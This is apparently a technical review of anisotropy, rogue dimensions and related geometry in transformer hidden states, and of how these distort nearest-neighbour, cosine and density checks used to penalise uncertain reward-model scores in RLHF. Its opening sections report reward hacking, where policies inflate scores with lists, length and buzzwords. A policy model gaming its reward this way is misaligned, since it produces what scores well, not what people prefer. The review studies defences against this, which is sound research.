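# Anisotropy, rogue dimensions and hubs in transformer embeddings, and what they do to distance-based checks on reward models

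## How distances between hidden states are used to judge a reward

A reward model is a neural network that estimates, as a number, how much people would like a language model's response. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training chatbots on human judgements. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. The reward model then replaces the human judges and scores responses written by the language model under training (the policy). The training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

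Training a policy on a reward model's scores works as long as those scores are meaningful. As training changes the policy, it eventually produces responses unlike those that people compared to train the reward model. The reward model still scores these responses, but the score alone doesn't show whether it is reliable. One check that takes little compute is to measure how far the vector from which the reward model computes the score lies from the vectors of familiar responses. These vectors have a somewhat unusual geometry, which affects whether the check works.

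### A score from one hidden state

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector for every token at every layer. That vector is the token's hidden state, and it typically has a few thousand coordinates. In an ordinary language model a last matrix turns the final-layer hidden state into a probability for each possible next token. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, give the usual recipe for a reward model: replace that matrix with a single vector $w$, the scalar head. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ the reward is then

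$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h,$$

where $h$ is the final-layer hidden state at the last token of the prompt and response, the scored token. The dot product multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and sums the results. One position can stand for the whole text because the last token's hidden state draws on all the tokens before it.

Training fits $w$, and usually the rest of the network too, to the preference pairs. The loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that people prefer response $y_c$ to response $y_r$ is

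$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A reward gap of 0 between two responses gives each a 50% probability of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring one about 88%. The loss for a pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the response people chose. The loss depends only on the gap, so the absolute level of a reward has no fixed meaning. The loss also doesn't produce an error bar for the reward.

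The reward $r$ depends only on how far the hidden state $h$ extends along $w$, so two hidden states that differ only at right angles to $w$ get the same reward, however far apart they are. A distance between hidden states can detect that difference.

### Reward hacking and the penalty for unfamiliarity

In reward hacking, a policy earns high scores from a reward model without producing what people prefer. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, mention responses that copy a style without its substance and responses that are too cautious. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports that after training on a helpfulness task, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% of the responses in the preference data (preferred and rejected alike). On a summarisation task, the summaries doubled in length, although people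 had shown only a slight preference for longer ones. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, report that with a standard reward model, the policy's win rate peaked at around step 600 of training and then declined.

A single bad reward score can distort a training update. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that wrote four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. A concise, useful response scored 8.0, while a long one full of bold type and repeated buzzwords scored 20.0. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each response with the average of its group, which the 20.0 had raised to 9.0. The useful response therefore scored below average, and the update pushed the policy away from it.

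The natural remedy is to subtract something from scores that deserve little trust:

$$r^*(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, u(x,y),$$

where $u$ measures uncertainty about the reward and $\lambda > 0$ sets the size of the penalty. In the example above, the ranking of the two answers flips once the long one's penalty exceeds the short one's by more than 12 points. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies such a penalty to best-of-N sampling, in which a model generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The condition for success there is that $u$ be small for typical responses and large for atypical ones. The idea is not new. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) already suggested that an agent should defer to a human, or act cautiously, on inputs that do not resemble the training data. There is also an alternative to the penalty: Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in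 *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, send the uncertain pairs to a stronger and more expensive judge.

All of this needs a good uncertainty estimate $u$. The most common way to get one is to train an ensemble of reward models and take the spread of their scores. *Helping or Herding?* found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because every member gave high scores to the lists and the long summaries. It suggests that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close calls between responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. It recommends methods that explicitly represent the shift away from the preference data. A distance to that data does so directly, and it takes little extra compute because the reward model has to compute $h$ anyway.

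Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, took this route. Their uncertainty uses only final-layer hidden states:

$$u = b\sqrt{h^\top M^{-1} h}.$$

Here $b$ is a constant, and the matrix $M$ is the sum of $hh^\top$ over all the responses in the preference data, plus a small term that keeps the inverse stable. The result is larger when $h$ points in directions that the preference data covered less. It measures distance from the origin rather than from the average hidden state, which matters if that average is far from the origin. Policies trained with this penalty beat policies trained without it in 33.5% of comparisons on a dialogue dataset and lost in 27.0%; on summaries, they won 50% and lost 30%. They also beat policies that used an ensemble of three smaller reward models.

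*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives the size of the penalty for the case where beliefs about the reward follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The cautious reward is $\mu - \sigma^2/2\beta$, where $\beta$ is, by default, the weight that RLHF already puts on keeping the policy close to its starting point. The paper adds that the variance term helps only if it tracks the reward model's actual uncertainty, and putting a distance in the formula does not make it a variance. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared several methods that derive both $r$ and $u$ from one hidden state, and found that the network's size and the model it was initialized from had the most meaningful effect on performance.

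### Nearest-neighbour and density scores

A distance check starts with a reference set of hidden states from familiar responses. These responses may come from the preference data used to train the reward model or from the policy before reinforcement learning. Developers do not always release the preference data, so outsiders cannot always use it.

The Euclidean distance between two hidden states $a$ and $b$ is the ordinary straight-line distance, $\|a-b\| = \sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}$. The cosine compares directions only:

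$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine of 1 and a Euclidean distance of 5. If all vectors have length 1, the squared Euclidean distance between $a$ and $b$ equals $2 - 2\cos(a,b)$, so the two measures rank neighbours identically.

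The nearest-neighbour score measures how far a new hidden state is from its $k$ nearest points in the reference set. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) uses only the distance to the $k$-th nearest point, and reports that averaging the distances to all $k$ performs about as well. It sets the threshold from familiar data only, for instance so that 95% of familiar items pass. The score gives a rough estimate of density, because a large distance to the $k$-th nearest point means that reference points are rare in that region. The paper's experiments used vectors from image classifiers. Familiar images had longer vectors than unfamiliar ones, so distances among familiar images could be large, when the method needs them to be small.

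A density score instead fits a probability distribution to the reference set and measures how probable the new point is under that distribution. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues note in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) that the distribution is usually one Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) or a mixture of several. Scoring a new response this way takes little computation.

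A Gaussian is defined by its mean and covariance. The mean is the average hidden state. The covariance is a table that gives the variance of each coordinate and how much each pair of coordinates rises and falls together. With 4,000 coordinates, the table has 16 million entries, too many to read directly, but its eigenvectors and eigenvalues summarize it. If we picture the reference set as a cloud of points shaped like a stretched ball, the eigenvectors are the cloud's perpendicular axes, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its axis. The eigenvalues, sorted from largest to smallest, form the spectrum. Its head is the few directions with the most variance, and its tail is the many with little.

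The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the mean in units of the spread along each direction. For a single Gaussian, ranking points from smallest to largest Mahalanobis distance is the same as ranking them from highest to lowest density. For example, if two coordinates each have mean zero and variance 5, and their covariance is 4, the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are 9 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1). The standard deviations in those directions are the square roots, 3 and 1. The points (3, 3) and (3, −3) are both 4.24 from the mean, but the first is 1.4 standard deviations away and the second is 4.2, so the Gaussian density is about 3,000 times higher at the first.

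### How well a score separates familiar from unfamiliar

Researchers usually evaluate such scores by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen unfamiliar item above a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUROC of 100% means the ranking is perfect, 50% is no better than chance, and anything lower means the score tends to rank familiar items above unfamiliar ones.

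In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a score for detecting unfamiliar responses on a reward model for English summaries. They made the responses unfamiliar by translating them into French, Spanish and German. The score reached an AUROC of 72.8%, meaning it would rate a random translated pair of summaries as less familiar than a random English pair about 73% of the time. At a threshold that accepts 95% of the English pairs, it also accepts 71% of the translated ones. The score uses only the rewards and treats high rewards as a sign of familiarity, so a hacked response with a spuriously high reward would look more familiar. This is a good argument for using the hidden state instead.

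The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of network. With one image classifier, Sun, Ming and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 80% from a nearest-neighbour score on a set of unfamiliar scene photographs. A Gaussian-based score on the same network got 42%, worse than chance. AUROC depends only on ranking, so a score can have a high AUROC and still make a poor penalty, because $\lambda u$ depends on the size of $u$.

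### Two premises

The method works only if distance between hidden states tracks unfamiliarity and unfamiliarity tracks error in the reward. The following sections test the first condition, which is about geometry.

The second has some support. When LeVine and colleagues translated the responses, the reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred summary fell from 72.3% to 65.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to imitate a larger one that stood in for human judgement, and found that their uncertainty measure rose as the gap between the two models' scores grew. But both tended to grow during training, so this is weaker evidence that $u$ can single out the bad responses within one batch. An unusual response may also simply be good. A correct proof by an uncommon method, or an apt joke in a dataset of earnest advice, would incur the penalty along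 with the buzzwords. Zhang and colleagues warn that too large a penalty can keep training from finding a good policy.

The first premise can fail in at least three ways. First, hidden states may all have a large component in the same direction. If two perpendicular vectors of length 1 each gain the same component of length 10, perpendicular to both, their cosine rises from 0 to 0.99, and unrelated responses look nearly identical. Second, a single coordinate may dominate the distance. If one coordinate out of 4,000 has a standard deviation of 100 and the rest have 1, that coordinate supplies about 71% of the average squared distance, whatever it encodes. Third, some points in the reference set may lie near almost everything, so even a very strange response has close neighbours and gets a low nearest-neighbour score.

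## Anisotropy, or why hidden states point in similar directions

A set of vectors is isotropic if its vectors are spread evenly across all directions, and anisotropic if they point in some directions more than others. In an isotropic set, the average cosine between two randomly chosen vectors is 0. In many transformers, the average for hidden states from unrelated texts is above 0.9. Researchers often describe such hidden states as lying in a narrow cone.

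Anisotropy covers two properties that can occur separately. The first is a mean offset, where the average hidden state lies far from the origin, so all hidden states share a large component. This distorts cosines but does not affect Euclidean distances. The second is unequal variance, where hidden states differ much more along some directions than along others. This distorts both cosines and Euclidean distances, and centring (subtracting the mean) does not remove it.

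### A mean offset and unequal variance

To see what an offset does, write a hidden state as $x = m + z$. Here $m$ is the average hidden state, and $z$ is the part particular to one text, which averages to zero. For two unrelated texts,

$$x \cdot x' = \|m\|^2 + m \cdot z' + z \cdot m + z \cdot z'.$$

The last three terms average to zero, which leaves $\|m\|^2$. The squared length of a hidden state averages $\|m\|^2 + E\|z\|^2$, where $E$ stands for the average over texts. If the lengths don't vary much, the expected cosine is therefore

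$$E\cos(x,x') \approx \frac{\|m\|^2}{\|m\|^2 + E\|z\|^2}.$$

With $\|m\| = 3$ and $E\|z\|^2 = 1$, this gives 0.9. Centring removes $m$ from both vectors and brings the expected cosine down to about 0. The Euclidean distance between the two vectors is $\|z - z'\|$ both before and after centring, because $m$ cancels. The offset therefore does not affect a nearest-neighbour score that uses Euclidean distance.

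The earlier example of two coordinates whose covariance has eigenvalues 9 and 1 shows the effect of unequal variance. The mean is already zero, so centring changes nothing. The average cosine is also zero, because two random points are as likely to lie at opposite ends of the long axis as at the same end. But the long axis contributes 90% of the average squared distance between points. If that axis encodes a property unrelated to whether a response is familiar, Euclidean distance mostly measures that property.

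### What the measures respond to

The most common measure of anisotropy is the average cosine between independently drawn pairs of hidden states. If every hidden state is scaled to length 1, this average is exactly the squared length of their mean. A high average cosine therefore always means that the directions have an offset, but the measure misses unequal variance around the origin.

A second measure is the top direction's share of the variance. *MLLM-Microscope* (Mussabayev and Mussabayev, 2026) computes it from centred data as $\lambda_1 / \sum_i \lambda_i$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance. Without centring, the offset would count as variance, and the share in the example with $\|m\| = 3$ would be at least 90% even if $z$ varied equally in all directions.

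Effective rank estimates how many directions the data really use. One of several definitions is

$$R = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

which equals $n$ if all $n$ directions have the same variance and 1 if a single direction has all of it. A cruder alternative is to count the principal components (the eigenvectors of the covariance, largest variance first) needed to reach a fixed share of the variance. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, use such a count with a share of 98%.

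*IsoScore* (2021) introduced a score that runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means equal variance in every direction. Its algorithm takes the list of variances along the principal components, scales the list to length $\sqrt{n}$, measures how far it lies from a list of ones, and rescales the result. The algebra simplifies to

$$\text{IsoScore} = \frac{R - 1}{n - 1},$$

so IsoScore is effective rank on a different scale. It depends only on the covariance, and an offset of any size leaves it unchanged.

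The table shows these measures for two artificial clouds of points in 100 dimensions. The round cloud has $\|m\| = 3$ and a variance of 0.01 in every direction. The stretched cloud has a mean of zero, with 90% of its variance in one direction and the rest spread evenly over the other 99.

| Measure | Round cloud far from the origin | Stretched cloud around the origin |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | 0.9 | 0 |
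| Top direction's share of variance | 1% | 90% |
| Components for 98% of variance | 98 | 81 |
| Effective rank $R$ | 100 | 1.2 |
| IsoScore | 1 | 0.002 |

Of the two clouds, only the round one is anisotropic by average cosine, yet it is perfectly isotropic by IsoScore. The component count is nearly the same for both, because the other cloud's 99 small variances add up to a tenth of its total. Two papers that use different measures can therefore reach different conclusions about whether a model is anisotropic from the same hidden states.

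### Measurements from 2019 to 2026

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) made the idea of a narrow cone well known. It examined two early transformers, BERT and GPT-2, and an older recurrent network, ELMo. For each layer, Ethayarajh averaged the cosine similarity between randomly sampled words in different contexts. In GPT-2 the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then climbed steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. Higher layers were generally more anisotropic in BERT and ELMo too, though BERT's second-to-last layer was more anisotropic than its last. The only isotropic layer was ELMo's input layer, which ignores context.

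Ethayarajh also showed why a cosine means little without this baseline. If the hidden states of random words have an average cosine of 0.99, then two hidden states of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than those of an average random pair, even though 0.95 would otherwise suggest they are nearly identical.

Hidden states in newer models still lie in a narrow cone. Holmström and colleagues measured 21 language models on sentences in ten languages, at the layer where each model's representations of the languages overlapped most. The average cosine similarity ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. OPT-6.7B, an older and mainly English model, and Qwen3-8B, a newer multilingual one, both reached 0.99, but covering 98% of the variance took 3,477 components in OPT and two in Qwen3-8B. This is strong evidence that a shared offset and unequal variance across directions are separate properties of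 real models.

Holmström and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to identify a token's language. In models like Qwen3-8B, a classifier given only the dominant components did no better than chance at these layers, while one given only the remaining components was right 96–99% of the time. A distance dominated by two such directions could therefore miss a change of language, the change LeVine and colleagues used to make responses unfamiliar in the experiment described earlier.

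In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) measured three code models, averaging the hidden states of each program into one vector. They report the average cosine alongside the length of the mean vector divided by the average length. According to the formula above, squaring this ratio should give roughly the average cosine, and it does:

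| Model | Average cosine, range over layers | Mean-norm ratio | Ratio squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarEncoder | 0.94–0.98 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.94–0.98 |
| CodeLlama | 0.74–0.97 | 0.85–0.99 | 0.72–0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.84–0.95 | 0.92–0.97 | 0.85–0.94 |

A reward model uses only the hidden state of the last token, so measurements at that position are more relevant than averages over a text. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the last-token hidden states of different prompts and found average cosines of around 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model, but around 0.8 in a Pythia model. The values hardly changed across the layers compared, which did not include the final one. An earlier paper found that cosines in Llama rise with depth. It compared tokens within the same prompt, which share much of their context, so the choice of pairs can change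 the result as much as the choice of model.

*Isotropy Cliffs* (Coskun, Rottach and colleagues, 2026) also used the last token, in five models answering multiple-choice questions. IsoScore was about 0.004 in early layers, rose to a peak of about 0.012 and then dropped sharply. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, these values correspond to effective ranks of about 17 and 50. At the drop, the hidden states separated into clusters by correct answer, so some of the unequal variance carries the information the model needs for its task.

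The largest model in any of these comparisons of averages is DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) compares it with GPT-OSS-120B and four other models. The paper measures input token embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer, so its results are not direct evidence about hidden states. Leaving aside the small SmolLM2-135M, Shravan describes GPT-OSS-120B as about 60 times more anisotropic than the next model, because its mean embedding has a length of 22 against 0.35. But the average cosine between GPT-OSS-120B embeddings is only 0.05, lower than the next model's 0.13. The length of the mean is informative only relative to the length of the embeddings, which the formula implies is typically about 100 for GPT-OSS-120B, so a mean of length 22 is a small offset.

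These input embeddings are mostly close to isotropic, with an average cosine of 0.02 in Qwen3-32B and 0.01 in DeepSeek-V3-Base. Holmström and colleagues' figure of 0.99 is for Qwen3-8B, a smaller model in the same family as Qwen3-32B, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the cone forms inside the network.

Anisotropy also depends on what enters the network. Mussabayev and Mussabayev examined two models that combine images and text, both built on the language model Mistral-7B. In LLaVA-NeXT, the top direction's share for image tokens rose and then fell through the layers. In OmniFusion, which processes images more heavily before passing them to the language model, the share stayed low throughout. However, they used only 16 examples.

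### Rare tokens and a common drift

In 2019, Gao and colleagues proposed that rare tokens cause the cone. The argument starts from how a language model learns to predict the next token. The model has an output vector $e_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, and the larger $e_v \cdot h$ is, the more probable it considers that token. Whenever $v$ turns out not to be the next token, a training step changes its output vector by

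$$\Delta e_v = -\eta\, p_v\, h,$$

where $p_v$ is the probability the model gave to $v$ and $\eta$ is the step size. This moves $e_v$ away from the current hidden state. A common token is often the right answer, and those steps pull its vector back. A rare token almost never gets such a pull, so its vector drifts away from the average hidden state, in the same direction as the vectors of all the other rare tokens. Many models use one table for both input and output vectors (tied embeddings), and then the drift affects the inputs as well. *Shrink the longest* (2025) treats this as a partial explanation of anisotropy.

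Biś and colleagues (2021) argued that the representations undergo a common drift, again because training keeps pushing rare and unused tokens in a consistent direction. They found that subtracting the mean left the vectors almost perfectly isotropic, according to *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2023). A common drift explains an offset shared by all the vectors, but it doesn't explain why two components hold 98% of the variance in Qwen3-8B, because principal component analysis already subtracts the mean.

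Godey and colleagues tested the rare-token account on models that build their representations from characters or bytes. These models should be much less anisotropic if rare words or word pieces are the only cause. All of them had substantial average cosines in at least one layer, and ByT5 and CANINE-c, which also predict characters or bytes, had higher averages than the rest. Three families of speech models, which don't take written words as input, had average cosines of at least 0.2 in every layer. Together, these results mean that rare tokens can't be the only cause of the cone, though they may contribute to it.

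### Self-attention

Godey and colleagues suggest that anisotropy comes from self-attention, the operation that lets a token's hidden state draw on other tokens by taking a weighted average of vectors derived from them. They fed random sequences of embeddings to a single, randomly initialized BERT-style block, adding the same vector to every input to imitate a drift. The outputs had a slightly higher average cosine similarity than the inputs, whatever the size of the added vector. This is not too surprising, because averaging preserves what vectors share and shrinks their differences.

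As the added vector grew, the attention weights also became more concentrated on a few tokens. Trained models often have such concentrated weights, so Godey and colleagues hypothesise that training may favour an offset because it helps to produce them. The effect on attention was small when the added vector was small, and they didn't follow a model through training.

They also argue that drift cannot explain anisotropy in general, because in several models the length of the average hidden state does not track the average cosine across layers, and some layers have a high average cosine but a fairly short mean. This test has the same problem as the comparison with GPT-OSS-120B. Hidden states can be much longer in one layer than in another, so the mean can get longer even as the average cosine falls. A high average cosine still implies that the hidden states, once scaled to unit length, have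 a mean well away from zero.

Hidden states can form a cone without self-attention. ELMo, which has no self-attention, showed a cone in 2019. Mamba, a newer kind of network that processes text through a running state, also lacks self-attention, and *Lost in State Space* (Wagh and Singh, 2026) reports an average cosine of 0.9999 between Mamba's vectors for different sentences. The first eight coordinates of Mamba's vectors for a sentence about a cat and one about quantum entanglement differed only in the third or fourth decimal place.

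Self-attention does not always produce a cone either. Among the vision transformers that Godey and colleagues tested, MiT was isotropic in all layers and ViT had low average cosines throughout. Most convolutional networks, which process images without self-attention, were isotropic too. For language, *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024) reports that the large Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces. This seems to conflict with the average cosine of 0.8 for a Pythia model in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*. The two results may differ in model size, tokens sampled or measure, and the artificial clouds above show how much the choice of measure alone can change the result. Even so, the Llama and Mistral models, with average cosines of 0.2, are far from the near-perfect alignment that Ethayarajh found in GPT-2.

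The direction of attention doesn't have a consistent effect on anisotropy either. Models like Llama let each token draw only on earlier tokens. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) examined versions further trained with attention in both directions. The average cosine similarity rose in every layer of Sheared-Llama-1.3B, although they had expected less anisotropy. Additional training to tell sentences apart lowered the average cosine similarity in one variant and raised it in another.

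### Frequent tokens and tangent directions

The explanations so far mainly concern the offset. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) describe how training could produce unequal variance. They assume that the vectors near any given point lie close to a smooth curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the whole space. Directions along the surface at that point are called tangent, and directions at right angles to it are called normal.

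If a vector lies a small distance $t$ from the point along the tangent, the curvature takes it off the tangent plane by an amount of order $t^2$, or roughly 0.01 when $t = 0.1$. The training update to a layer's weights is a product of the error signal and the layer's input, so the update is also smaller along normal directions, by a factor of order $t$. The updated layer responds more strongly to tangent directions, so the next updates are again larger along them. Over many steps, a few directions could come to dominate.

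This argument works only if $t$ is small, and Bernas and colleagues expect that condition to hold best for frequent tokens. They measured how far each token's embedding was from its average position across training checkpoints. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, frequent tokens moved less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and the logarithm of frequency. In the two EuroBERT models, which learn by filling in masked words, the correlations were about −0.2 and 0.1.

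They then tested the main prediction on ten language models. For each model, they estimated the tangent directions from early hidden states, then compared the strength of the training gradient along these with its strength along the same number of normal directions. Early in training, the gradient energy per direction was often ten or more times higher along the tangent. The effect weakened later. In the last layer of EuroBERT-610m, for example, the ratio fell from 20.6 to 1.6. Bernas and colleagues conclude that the anisotropy mostly arises early and then persists.

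I would expect part of this result even if the theory were wrong.

The gradient is a sum of products of error signals and centred hidden states, so it tends to be larger in directions where the hidden states vary more. The estimated tangent directions are by construction those in which the early hidden states varied most. The experiment shows that training reinforces directions that already dominate, but it is weaker evidence that curvature is the cause.

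Holmström and colleagues list other causes that researchers have proposed, including effects of Adam, the standard algorithm for computing training updates. They also mention a variant, Coupled Adam, that suppresses anisotropy. A few coordinates with extreme values can also create a cone by themselves, as the next section explains. No single cause accounts for all the measurements, so anyone who relies on distances in a particular reward model needs to measure that model's geometry.

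### A cosine threshold inside a cone

Suppose a developer accepts a response as familiar if its hidden state has a cosine of at least 0.8 with some member of the reference set. For isotropic vectors this would be a demanding test. In the example with $\|m\| = 3$, two unrelated hidden states already have a cosine of about 0.9. If the particular parts $z$ and $z'$ are equally long and at right angles to $m$, the uncentred cosine is

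$$\cos(x,x') = a + (1-a)\cos(z,z'),$$

where $a$ is the average cosine. With $a = 0.9$, everything from exactly opposite to identical falls between 0.8 and 1, so the test accepts every response. With $a = 0.99$, the range starts at 0.98.

The cone shrinks a penalty in the same way. If the uncertainty $u$ is 1 minus the cosine, then $a = 0.99$ makes $u$ a hundred times smaller than it would be after centring, and $\lambda$ must be a hundred times larger to compensate. Rounding can also become a problem, because in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, so the range from 0.98 to 1 contains only about six values.

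Anisotropy disrupts rankings much less than fixed thresholds. In the formula, a higher $\cos(z,z')$ always gives a higher $\cos(x,x')$, so the order of the neighbours stays the same. Wagh and Singh found an average cosine of 0.984 between sentence vectors from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, yet the cosines had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human ratings of similarity. For Mamba, vectors with an average cosine of 0.9999 had a rank correlation of 0.32, while another set with a slightly lower average cosine, 0.9966, had a correlation of 0.24. Holmström and colleagues scored how often tokens from different languages are nearest neighbours by cosine, on a scale from 0 to 1. Centring changed the score by only 0.003 on average across their 21 models.

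A developer can therefore keep the uncentred cosine and set the threshold from familiar responses, as with the nearest-neighbour score. That threshold applies only to the model and layer it came from. A cutoff of 0.7 would be strict for hidden states whose cosines average 0.2, but would exclude almost nothing if they average 0.8 with little spread.

The order of neighbours can change when the particular parts differ in length. Suppose a new hidden state has $\|z\| = 2$, twice the distance of a typical reference point from the mean, and its $z$ points in an unrelated direction. Its uncentred cosine with that reference point is about 0.79, compared with 0.9 for an unrelated hidden state at the usual distance. After centring, both cosines are 0. In this case the offset makes the cosine sensitive to distance from the mean, so centring removes a sign that the response is unusual.

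## Rogue dimensions and massive activations

In several older models, a single coordinate supplies most of the component that unrelated hidden states share. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) coined the term "rogue dimension" in *All Bark and No Bite* for a coordinate that dominates cosine or Euclidean distance in this way. Massive activations, a related phenomenon, are values thousands of times larger than normal that appear at only a few tokens, usually including the first. Papers often treat the two as one, but the difference matters for a distance check because a rogue dimension can affect every hidden state in the reference set, while massive activations mostly occur at tokens other than the scored one.

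### Splitting the cosine by coordinate

The cosine of two vectors with $d$ coordinates is a sum with one term per coordinate:

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The vectors $u = (10, 1, 2)$ and $v = (10, 2, -1)$ both have a squared length of 105, so their three coordinates contribute 100/105, 2/105 and −2/105 to the cosine, which is about 0.95. The last two contributions cancel, so the whole cosine comes from the first coordinate, and without it the vectors are at right angles.

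Averaging each term over many random pairs gives each coordinate's contribution to the average cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel computed these contributions for BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, each with 12 layers and 768 coordinates. They ran the models on 128-token passages from Wikipedia and drew 500,000 random pairs of tokens. If all coordinates contributed equally, each would supply 0.13% of the average cosine.

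In XLNet, one coordinate supplied 99.0% of the average cosine in layer 10 and 99.6% in layer 11. In layer 11 of GPT-2, three coordinates supplied about 27% each. In word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, the largest contribution was 3%. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five largest contributors, the average cosine was at most 0.25 in every layer of all four models. The cone in these models therefore lay mostly along a few coordinate axes.

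XLNet's last layer shows how one coordinate can do this. It had a mean of 180, while the other 767 coordinates averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If the large coordinate were exactly 180 for every token, the earlier formula for a mean offset would give an expected cosine of

$$\frac{180^2}{180^2 + 767 \times 0.77^2} \approx 0.986.$$

The measured average was lower, 0.884, because the coordinate is not really constant. For example, if it were near zero for 5% of tokens, only about 90% of pairs would have the large value in both tokens, and the average would fall to about 0.89. (The 5% is an illustration, not a measurement.)

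### Constant and variable coordinates

A coordinate that is 180 for every token cancels in the Euclidean distance but raises the cosine, as any mean offset does. In the XLNet example, if the rest of each hidden state has the same length, all cosines lie between 0.972 and 1, even between hidden states whose other coordinates are exactly opposite. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* proves the limiting case for image models, that the directions of two vectors converge as a coordinate they share grows.

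A coordinate that varies a lot distorts both measures. Suppose the large coordinate has a standard deviation of 50. It adds 2 × 50² = 5,000 to the average squared distance between two tokens, while the other 767 coordinates together add about 910, so it supplies 85% of the total. If its mean is zero, it does not raise the average cosine, so a low average cosine does not rule out a rogue dimension.

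Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also tested whether the same pairs still looked alike without the coordinates that contributed most to the cosines. They computed the squared correlation, $r^2$, between the cosines before and after removing those coordinates. A value of 1 means the remaining coordinates account for all the differences in the original cosine between pairs, and a value near 0 means they account for almost none.

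| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest coordinate | $r^2$, one removed | $r^2$, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.370 | 69% | 0.213 | 0.214 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97% | 0.028 | 0.024 |

In BERT's layer 11, ranking by cosine was thus almost the same as ranking by one of the 768 coordinates. The problem grew with depth in most of the models. In the first few layers of XLNet, for example, removing a coordinate left $r^2$ above 0.99.

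They repeated the test with Euclidean distance, removing the coordinates with the highest variance. The published figures for RoBERTa and XLNet are identical to the cosine figures, apparently by mistake, so only GPT-2 and BERT provide separate evidence. In BERT's last layer, $r^2$ was still 0.99 after removing one coordinate, so no single coordinate dominated Euclidean distance there, although one supplied 69% of the average cosine. In GPT-2's layer 9, by contrast, removing three coordinates lowered $r^2$ to 0.002 for Euclidean distance but only to 0.490 for cosine. Switching from cosine to Euclidean distance would therefore help in BERT's last layer but make things worse in GPT-2's layer 9.

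### What rogue dimensions encode

A coordinate's dominance of distance might be justified if the model relies on it equally heavily. Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measured how much the model's token probabilities changed, over 10,000 predictions. Rogue dimensions often affected the predictions more than ordinary ones did, but far less than their share of the cosine would suggest. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated cosine had almost no effect. The mismatch was milder in BERT.

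Many rogue dimensions had distinctive values at the first token of the input or at full stops. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine between first tokens was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. A distance that depends on such a dimension could separate full stops from other tokens very well but reflect little of a text's content. Some rogue dimensions are probably useful, though. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) argues that they make a model more likely to predict frequent tokens.

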